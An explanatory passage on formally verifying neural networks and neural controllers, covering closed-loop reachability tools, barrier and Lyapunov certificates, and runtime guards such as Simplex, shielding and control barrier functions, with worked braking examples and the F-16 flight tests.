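Sceptics object that local robustness is weak evidence that a network does its job. A robust network can still be wrong, and the proof covers only small neighbourhoods around images that are already labelled. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that for most tasks nobody can define all the inputs a network will encounter in operation. For example, the proof would not cover a cyclist at dusk who looks unlike any in the labelled images.

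Robustness is only part of correctness, but a necessary part. If two images look identical to people and the network labels them differently, at least one label is wrong. Random tests can miss such an error even when an attacker can find it, but a proof of robustness rules it out.

Combining proof with testing answers the objection that robustness has nothing to do with correctness. The figure of 66.0% for CIFAR-10 counts only images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier has proved that nothing within two steps changes the label. A network that labels every image "frog" would be perfectly robust but score only 10%. Because the figure comes from 10,000 test images, it estimates, to within about one percentage point, how often the network will be both right and robust on new images from the same source. The estimate doesn't apply to images from other sources, and 66%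 is far below the reliability anyone would demand of a car.

The objection is much weaker for networks that read physical measurements, because engineers can often state what a right answer looks like over a whole range of inputs, as they did for ACAS Xu. The competition also includes networks that predict how to run a power grid. Their properties require the predicted voltages, flows and generator outputs to stay within the grid's limits, to within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of these 69 properties and refuted six. Another set, from the aerospace company Collins, covers networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of its properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings fall within given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 problems in that set, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, and an engineer can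 take each counterexample back to the people who trained the network.

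## What can be proved about a neural controller and its machine together?

An engineer can check an estimate of a part's remaining life in isolation. A braking command is harder to judge because its safety depends on what the car does next and on the commands that follow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for tasks such as regulating cooling towers. Fink, Adiego and colleagues explain in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that methods for verifying isolated networks are generally not enough when a network controls a machine. A proof about the closed loop of controller and machine has to cover whole sequences of states.

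### Following every run at once

A simulation follows one run of a machine. A reachability tool follows all possible runs together by repeating four steps:

1. It encloses the current states in a simple shape, such as a box with a lowest and a highest value for each quantity.
2. It bounds the commands that the network could give anywhere in that shape, using the same bound propagation as for an isolated network.
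3. It works out where the machine's equations could take any of these states, under any of these commands, before the next command arrives.
4. It checks that no state along the way breaks the specification, then starts again from the new set of states.

In the car-following problem, the network gives a command every tenth of a second, so five seconds take 50 rounds. A car could get too close and recover between two commands, so the tool has to cover every moment in between. Several tools do this with *Taylor models*, which approximate the motion by a polynomial and add an interval guaranteed to contain the error.

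### Why the computed set grows

Let $x$ be a machine's position relative to its target. Suppose a network has learned to command $u = -0.5x$, and each command moves the machine to $x + u$. The distance to the target then halves at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

A tool that keeps only ranges, by contrast, finds that the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this to the position's range of −1 to 1, and concludes that the machine could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. That range includes impossible cases, such as a machine at 1 receiving the command meant for a machine at −1. The error compounds, and after ten steps the calculated range is about −58 to 58, while the real machine is within 0.001 of its target.

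Linear relaxation avoids most of this growth because it bounds the command by an expression in $x$. If the tool bounds the command within 0.05 of $-0.5x$, the next position is within 0.05 of $0.5x$. The computed range is then ±0.55 after one step and about ±0.1 after ten, which is still a hundred times too wide but no longer growing.

Boxes also lose information about which values occur together. For a cart on a spring, position and speed (in suitable units) move around a circle, so a square of starting states rotates and returns to its original place after one oscillation. If a tool draws a new upright box around the rotated one after every eighth of a turn, each box is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After one oscillation, the computed box is 16 times as wide as the real set.

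According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop tools frequently produced large errors of this kind. More elaborate shapes reduce these errors, and so does splitting the starting states into smaller boxes, but the number of boxes multiplies with each quantity that describes the machine. With 12 quantities, halving each range gives 4,096 boxes, and dividing each range into ten gives a trillion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by combining the forward calculation with a backward one.

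In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe a trade-off between two families of tools. Tools that pass a shape from one time step to the next lose too much precision, while tools that encode the network and the machine as one large optimisation problem cannot handle large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, links all the time steps into one long calculation and treats it much like a single network, with bounds that still refer to earlier states, then applies branch and bound. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scalability "the central obstacle".

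### Five seconds behind another car

In the 2026 comparison, all four tools proved the car-following specification over the full five-second horizon, and none took much more than three seconds to run. The fastest, immrax, took 0.12 seconds, although it solved the version in which the network reacts continuously.

A controller could pass this test by ignoring the car ahead and holding its speed. According to the equations of motion, the car ahead covers about 139 metres in the five seconds after it starts to brake. A following car that held the highest starting speed, 30.2 m/s, would cover 151 metres in that time. Even the shortest starting gap, 79 metres, would shrink only to about 67, and the specification requires 52.3 metres at that speed. But that controller would break the rule in under seven seconds and hit the other car after about ten. The proof does rule out a network that accelerates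 hard at the wrong moment, but it is weak evidence that the network brakes properly.

### What the tools can and cannot settle

The comparison had 12 problems, and Sasaki and colleagues ran all the tools on the same 64-core computer. Selected results show how much the outcome depends on the tool. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
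|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 33 s | 58 min | unsettled | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unsettled | 67 s | 14 min | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | unsettled | – |
| Robot navigation, training for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unsettled | – | unsettled | – |

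The drone has 12 state variables and must rise to about one metre and stay there. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes because it divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance from its target. At the worst starting point the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, so an error of one centimetre per second in the computed set of reachable states is enough to make the proof fail. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting speeds were at most half as high. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty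 to the curved form of the speed limit.

Frequent commands also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 commands in ten seconds. No tool verified the full version of this problem, and CORA succeeded only when the starting ranges were cut to 40% of their width.

The controllers in these problems have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, with no more than 12 inputs and six outputs. Some entries in the competition for isolated networks are far larger. Progress on the closed-loop problems has also been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) used the same 12 problems in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, having kept them from the year before. In 2026 essentially the same cases were proved, disproved or unsettled, and the main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster. The organisers keep the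 problems because several remain open, but they also want harder ones with larger networks.

### When the attempt finds a violation

In some of the 12 problems, the tools found runs that break the specification. One of these problems concerns VerticalCAS, a version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, one for each piece of advice it may have given a second earlier. In the test, another aircraft flies level about 130 feet below and 25 seconds away, while the pilot's aircraft descends towards that altitude. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for the next ten seconds.

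The outcome depends on the pilot as well as the networks. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked the system with a pilot who always responds with the middle acceleration that the advice allows, and with one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. With a starting descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the specification holds for both pilots. At 22.5 it holds only for the middle response, and at 25.5 and 28.5 it fails for both. These failures violate the specification as written, which ignores horizontal distance, but they are not near-collisions because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart. The tools found each violation in a fraction of a second.

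A simulated violation may result from rounding errors, so CORA repeats the run as a reachability calculation before it reports that a property is false.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Two controllers of the same size were compared on the robot navigation problem, in which each has to steer a robot around an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. The other was trained on small sets of states at a time, so that it learned to behave similarly across each set.

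CORA took 412 seconds to prove the ordinary controller correct and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. Since the robust controller was easier to verify with all three tools, the improvement is unlikely to be specific to one method. The comparison measures only how hard the proofs were, though, not whether the robust controller made the robot take a slower or longer route.

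### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds of operation does not cover the sixth, and extending the calculation gives its errors more time to grow. Engineers can avoid this with a *certificate*, which is a function of the machine's state. If the function satisfies one inequality about a single step, a property is guaranteed to hold at every later step.

Fink and colleagues give two example requirements for a temperature: it should settle around 30°C, and it must never exceed 60°C. A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles. If $g(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ and $x^*$ is the target, the function $V$ must satisfy

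$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(g(x)) < V(x) \qquad \text{for every other } x \text{ in the region}$$

$V$ works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If it falls at every step, the system keeps moving towards its target. For the machine that halves its distance, $V(x) = x^2$ works because its next value is $x^2/4$. If the tool can bound the command only to within 0.05, it can prove that $V$ falls only where the machine is more than 0.1 from its target. The proof then shows that the machine approaches the zone within 0.1 of its target, but not that it reaches the exact target.

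A *barrier certificate* proves that a system stays out of danger. The function $B$ must be zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. It must also satisfy

$$B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(g(x)) \le 0$$

so a system that starts on the safe side can never cross to the other. For the temperature limit, an obvious candidate is $B = T - 60$, where $T$ is the temperature. But this fails if the heater is still running at 59.9°C, because the next temperature may be above 60. A usable barrier has to account for how fast the temperature is rising, and finding such a function is usually the hard part.

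A verifier built for isolated networks can check a proposed certificate, because each of the certificate's conditions is an inequality over a set of states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one calculation that the verifier can bound. If the certificate is also a neural network, engineers can train it alongside the controller, use the verifier to find states where a condition fails, add these states to the training data, and repeat until the verifier proves that all the conditions hold.

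If this search fails, the controller may still be safe, because another certificate might have worked. Fink and colleagues describe constructing valid certificates for large networks as an active research challenge. In 2024, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reported that related work on guarantees with no time limit had handled networks of at most 30 neurons in similar settings.

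### Using a proof that already exists

For some machines, control engineers already know which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* introduces VerSAILLE, a method that uses this knowledge instead of searching for a new certificate. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions a safe controller may choose in each state. For a car, the envelope always permits full braking but permits acceleration only if the car could still brake in time afterwards.

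The physics behind that condition is simple. Suppose the car is closing on the one ahead at speed $v$, can slow down at a rate $b$, and has to wait up to $T$ seconds before its next decision. If it accelerates at $a$ during that time, it needs a gap longer than

$$vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance it closes while accelerating, and the last is the distance it then needs to brake. With $v = 10$ m/s, $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 5$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ seconds, the gap has to be more than 11.2 metres.

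*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for reasoning about programs that control machines described by differential equations. With a proof assistant for this logic, an engineer proves once that any controller that stays within the envelope avoids a collision, however long the journey lasts. A verifier then checks only the network. If it proves that the network chooses an action the envelope permits in every state from which braking can still prevent a collision, the guarantee applies to the network too. The verifier never computes a reachable set, so errors don't build up from step to step.

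The condition contains squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second algorithm, Mosaic, replaces the curves with straight pieces that are guaranteed to enclose them and splits the problem into queries that an ordinary verifier can handle. When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original curves, because the simplification may have created it. The combined method is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. For car following, it took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its violations.

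A harder test used another set of VerticalCAS networks, with 270 neurons each. The analysis covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and encounters between 6 and 40 seconds away, with the other aircraft in level flight, and excluded "clear of conflict" advice. The two networks used after the advice "do not climb" or "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one case, the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reverses to a descent. Six seconds later, the two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

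Here the failed proof is arguably more useful than a successful one, because it gives engineers a complete map of the dangerous states. They can use the map to retrain the network or to decide where another controller should take over. The same method showed that an airship's steering controller, which performed very well on average, was unsafe in large parts of its range because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. Ordinary tests had not revealed the problem.

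A guarantee with no time limit still depends on the model. The car-following proof assumes that the car ahead drives at a constant speed forever. The five-second proofs let it brake, but only in one prescribed way. VerSAILLE also needs an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, and such envelopes exist mainly for well-understood machines. The largest networks verified this way had 270 neurons, which is enough for compact advisory systems but far too few to process camera images.

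### No equation for a street scene

All these proofs assume that the network receives numbers such as distances, speeds and angles. If it receives camera images instead, the tool needs the set of all images that the camera could take in a given state. No equation relates a street scene to its pixels, and a single gap of 60 metres can produce countless images, depending on the sun, the rain, the colour of the car ahead and the dirt on the lens.

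One answer is to learn a substitute for the missing equation. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second neural network, called the generator, learns to produce a picture from the aircraft's position and heading. Two more inputs vary the rest of the picture to represent differences between images taken from the same place. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A verifier can bound that network's output, and the rest of the reachability calculation proceeds as before.

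The proof in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) required large simplifications. The researchers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut the number of values per image from 216,000 to 128. They also replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it, because the verifier could not easily handle the original.

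Such a proof covers every picture that the small generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but it does not show that the real camera's pictures are among them. If the training images contained no puddles or baggage carts, the generator will probably never produce one, and the proof does not apply when one appears on the taxiway. The similarity between generated and real images therefore becomes part of the assumption $A$. Engineers can test this similarity only for conditions that they have recorded. But if an accident happens with images that the generator can produce, the fault must lie somewhere other than the generator, for example in the equations of motion.

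### Proving some cases and testing the rest

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof. Engineers state how accurate perception has to be, prove that the rest of the system is safe if perception is that accurate, and test whether it is. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) built *ScenicProver*, a tool that combines such proofs and test results and calculates what they establish together.

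The main example is an emergency braking system with three sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three distance readings.

Each part has a *contract*, which states what it guarantees and under which assumptions. Perception must report the distance to within a set error. The controller must brake fully if the reported distance is too short for the current speed, and the brakes must then slow the car by a given amount. The researchers proved in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, that the car keeps a safe distance if every part meets its contract.

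Taking the median of the three readings makes part of the perception contract provable without analysing the learned model. If the radar and laser readings are both accurate, the median is one of them or lies between them, so it is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. In the example, these conditions hold in 35% of cases. ScenicProver doesn't need to test those cases, so it uses all its computing time to simulate the other 65%.

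After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could claim with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing without the sensor guarantees supported only 91.55% in the same time, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes. The higher bound reflects stronger evidence about the same car, and it still allows a failure in about one case in 18. More testing could not have raised the bound above 99%, because the researchers assumed that the brakes perform as specified in at least 99% of cases and the tool subtracts the remaining 1%.

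The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera-based system, each with an assumed guarantee under good conditions. Both guarantees and the other assumed limits apply together in 53% of cases. With eight hours of simulation, the combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the success rate, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. This roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate.

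These results do not solve the perception problem. In the braking example, the simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise instead of producing images. A neural network reading real camera images might miss a car altogether in many images in a row. The sensor manufacturers' guarantees are also assumed for the example. Vin and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical bounds hold for the simulated system, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Their method also covers only runs of limited length.

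The division into contracts is still useful when engineers change one component. Retraining the camera's model would invalidate the tests of perception, but the proofs about the controller and the median would remain valid. Writing such proofs may also be getting easier. The researchers spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but it cannot detect a wrong assumption about the sensors.

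## Can a simpler component keep an unproved AI safe?

Tools have verified some neural controllers together with the machines they control, but these controllers are tiny compared with the networks in self-driving cars, which can have millions of neurons. Engineers can instead leave a large network unproved and put a runtime guard between it and the machine. They need a safety proof only for the guard, which can be a short program based on the laws of motion. If the proof assumes nothing about the network, they can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

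### A second controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the classic design, called *Simplex*, in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody has proved safe runs the machine most of the time, while a simple controller with a safety proof stands by. At every step, a switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the complex controller's next command. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

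The complex controller may do anything while the machine stays inside the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe. This region is smaller than the set of states that look safe. A car one metre behind another at motorway speed has not hit anything, but no controller could prevent a crash if the car ahead braked hard. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller was new, and its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

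Engineers can work out the recovery region in advance, or the guard can check during operation where the machine could go next. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, describes a guard that computes the machine's reachable set, meaning the states it could reach from its current one, without analyzing the network's inner workings. The guard has to finish before the next command, so it computes a rough set first and refines it while time remains. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle near a pipeline, it predicted one set for normal operation and another for a failed thruster.

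### A braking guard, worked out

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s. The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², but the car behind manages only 6 m/s² and its guard takes half a second to react. To avoid a collision if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the car behind needs a gap in metres of at least

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} = 15 + 75 - 56.25 = 33.75$$

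The car behind covers 15 metres before its brakes act and 75 metres while braking. The car ahead stops within 56.25 metres, so the minimum gap is 33.75 metres. The guard passes on the AI's commands while the gap is above this minimum and brakes when the gap shrinks to it. If the AI might be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay before the brakes act, the minimum rises to 39.1 metres.

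If the sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the limit rises from 33.75 to a measured 35.75 metres, because the true gap may be 2 metres shorter than the reading. If the true gap is instead 2 metres longer than the reading, the guard brakes at 37.75 metres, 4 metres earlier than necessary. Allowing for a 1 m/s overestimate of the speed of the car ahead would add another 3.7 metres. If worn tyres reduce the following car's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the original 33.75-metre limit rises to 48.75 metres.

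Each margin makes the guard safer but reduces the number of cars the road can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 2,800 cars an hour with gaps of 33.75 metres and 2,000 with gaps of 48.75 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps, which makes the guard brake again.

The guard also does less than the car-following specification, which requires a gap of 52 metres at this speed. The AI could therefore follow much too closely for comfort without triggering the guard.

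### Removing the unsafe options

*Shielding*, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the idea to policies that learn by trial and error. Engineers build a simplified model of the surroundings and compute which actions keep the system safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces the learner's unsafe choices. It can also work during training, when a learner tries many bad actions.

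In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer derive such a restriction from a proof about a car approaching an obstacle. The proof allows for a disturbance, such as a slope, that reduces the car's deceleration by up to a stated amount. For a car braking from 30 m/s at 6 m/s², a disturbance of 1 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from 75 to 90 metres. The guard has to allow for the largest disturbance even if it is rare, because a long drive may well include it.

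A theorem prover turns the proved model into two checks that the car can run while driving. One determines which actions are safe, and the other compares the car's latest movement with the model's equations. If the car has just slid further than the equations allow, the actions listed as safe are no longer proved safe. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm then lets the AI choose any action and rewards it for returning to conditions that the equations describe. This worked quickly in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to work. The maker of a real car might prefer full braking, although that has no guarantee on ice either.

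### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the AI's command entirely, which can be abrupt. A *control barrier function* lets a guard make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. It is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is zero or more on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side, the reverse of the sign used for barrier certificates. For a machine that obeys $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, the guard requires

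$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer the machine gets, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. If the AI's command $u_{AI}$ meets the condition, the guard leaves it alone. Otherwise it solves

$$\min_u \|u-u_{AI}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to the condition above}$$

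which gives the nearest permitted command.

For a vehicle approaching a wall, the command $u$ is the speed and $h$ is the distance to the wall, so the condition becomes $u \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the speed limit is 20 m/s at 40 metres from the wall and 10 m/s at 20 metres. If the AI commands 15 m/s, the guard leaves the command unchanged at 40 metres and reduces it to 10 m/s at 20 metres.

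But a real vehicle can't change its speed instantly. To follow that limit down from 20 m/s, it would have to brake at 10 m/s², and the car in the earlier example can brake at only 6 m/s². Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.3 solves the problem, but the guard then starts to slow the car at 67 metres, twice the 33 metres it needs to stop. A better function would include the stopping distance, but such a function is much harder to find for an aircraft.

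### Guards on a fighter aircraft

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system to prevent them from flying into the ground. When it predicts a collision with the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. The system waits until the last moment to act because pilots would not tolerate interruptions to low flying.

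A guard based on control barrier functions flew on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights with 14 tests, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The guard did not use a ready-made formula for the safe region. It calculated what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from its current state $x$:

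$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\; \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre and $h$ is the margin to the nearest limit. The term with $h_b$ checks that after $T$ seconds the aircraft has reached a state in which it can stay safe. If $h_I$ is positive, the aircraft can still escape by turning.

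The guard then mixed the pilot's command $k_d$ with the command $k_b$ for the turn:

$$k = (1-\lambda)\,k_d + \lambda\,k_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h_I\}}$$

$\lambda$ is almost zero far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the guard has full control. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how early the change begins. This mixing avoids a calculation that becomes too slow for models with many variables, but it doesn't find the smallest possible correction.

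The aircraft stayed inside its altitude and position limits. In one test the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden area while the guard held the aircraft parallel to the area's edge. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the acceleration briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. For this limit the guard only capped the command, and the real control system responded in a more complex way than the model assumed. Fourteen random trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 19%. Deliberate attacks on the limits are more demanding than random trials, but they don't yield a failure rate.

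The guard also made the aircraft harder to fly. Near an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control moved between pilot and guard. The guard began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. A stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. Singletary runs a company that sells such systems, so independent tests would be useful.

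These flights had a human pilot, so they did not test the guard against an AI's mistakes. Learned controllers flew the same aircraft in mock dogfights in 2023, under a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

### Guards that depend on perception

The case for trusting the AI as little as possible comes from dependability engineering. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the premise that engineers need near-complete understanding of every critical component. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they want simpler systems that engineers do understand to guard those components. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention has shifted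 from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and argue that it should shift back.

A simpler component can guard an AI-controlled drone that has to stay within a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can measure the drone's position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so the guard needs no AI. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track so that it does not have to recognise cyclists.

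In a car on a public street, a guard can check a planned manoeuvre against a list of nearby people and vehicles. But if the learned perception system that supplies the list misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits that person. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards therefore need AI themselves, and that nobody can yet give strong assurance for that AI.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and it never correctly predicted her path.

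The car was a Volvo with factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode. Uber had also programmed its own software to delay emergency braking for one second because it worried about false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with the factory system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo had an interest in the result, the simulations suggest that a simpler system could have caught the more sophisticated one's mistake.

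Emergency braking covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which such systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. They suggest choosing among several simple guards according to the conditions. Radar and emergency braking might be enough in slow traffic, while a guard for motorways could detect hazards further ahead and reduce speed gently. Another component would have to recognise the conditions, and it would also need strong assurance.

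A guard can also cause accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

### When failure rates multiply

Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in one situation out of 10,000, and its guard fails in one out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

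$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-9}$$

of situations, or one in a billion. But suppose both use the same camera, and low sun blinds it. If the guard fails in a tenth of the cases in which the AI fails, the combined rate is

$$10^{-4} \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$$

or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times worse, with the same two individual failure rates. All of the guard's failures would then occur exactly when the AI needs it.

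A low failure rate in ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence that a guard works, because the guard is needed when the AI makes a dangerous error. By the 3/p rule, to support a claim that the guard misses no more than one in 100,000 of these errors, testers would need to observe about 300,000 of them without a miss. If the AI makes one such error per 10,000 situations, that would take about 3 billion situations.

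Separate cameras and separately trained networks would help, but some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a case, so even diverse systems could all fail on it.

Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that if a guard is simple enough to be free of faults, engineers can bound the combined failure rate by multiplying the AI's failure rate by the probability that the guard contains any fault. If the AI's failure rate is $10^{-4}$ and that probability is one in 1,000, the combined rate is at most $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$. The multiplication works because whether the guard contains a fault doesn't depend on which situation comes up next. The two estimates must not share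 a hidden error, though, and nobody could plausibly claim that a guard with learned perception is free of faults.

### Layers instead of a guardrail

A January 2025 white paper from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York discusses the popularity of AI "guardrails", a term also common for filters on language models. It favours layers of protection, which chemical plants have long used. One layer keeps the process within normal limits, another warns the operators, another shuts the plant down, and a wall contains any spill. Engineers count a layer as protection only if it works independently of the others and they can test it. The word "guardrail" suggests a single barrier at the edge and leaves open what happens if that barrier fails.

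Nuclear power stations work similarly. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a shutdown system provides the guarantee. The middle layer makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same for cars. For instance, a driving AI might classify an object as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake, unable to identify the object, would stop the car violently. A second AI designed only for safety could change lanes earlier. It would need no proof, because it would only reduce how often the proved but crude emergency brake has to act.

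### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A guard based on physics cannot detect whether a camera image resembles anything in the training data. A separate monitor can estimate this from the network's confidence or, as Bensalem and colleagues propose, from its internal responses. If the input looks unfamiliar, the machine slows down or signals for help.

Such monitors miss many unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Shiyu Liang and colleagues tested two monitors on a network trained with the CIFAR-10 thumbnails, each set to accept 95% of familiar images. A simple monitor based on the network's confidence also accepted 34.7% of images from a different collection, while their improved method accepted 4.3%. Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. On a later benchmark with 1,000 categories of photographs, the simple monitor missed more than half of such images.

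A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects the other 5%, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour for a camera that takes ten images a second. To reduce them, engineers can require several alarms in a row or set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the share of familiar cases rejected. But a more tolerant threshold misses more unfamiliar images. The monitor also measures only whether an image is familiar, while safety depends on whether the network interprets it correctly, and a network can be wrong about a familiar scene or right about a new one.

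### When the machine cannot stop

Every guard needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A car can usually stop, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and Waymo's cars blocked streets when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. The F-16's level turn moves it away from a boundary, but someone still has to fly the aircraft back and land it.

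A guard for an aircraft without a pilot would therefore need a fallback that can navigate, find an airport and land. The American company Garmin already makes a system that lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. In December 2025, the system landed one near Denver after a loss of cabin pressure. But such a fallback is much more complex than a braking rule. This weakens the main argument for guards, which is that they are simple enough to prove.

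Switching a machine off can also be dangerous. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. Their fuel still needed cooling, but the tsunami disabled the power supply for the cooling systems.

### People as the fallback

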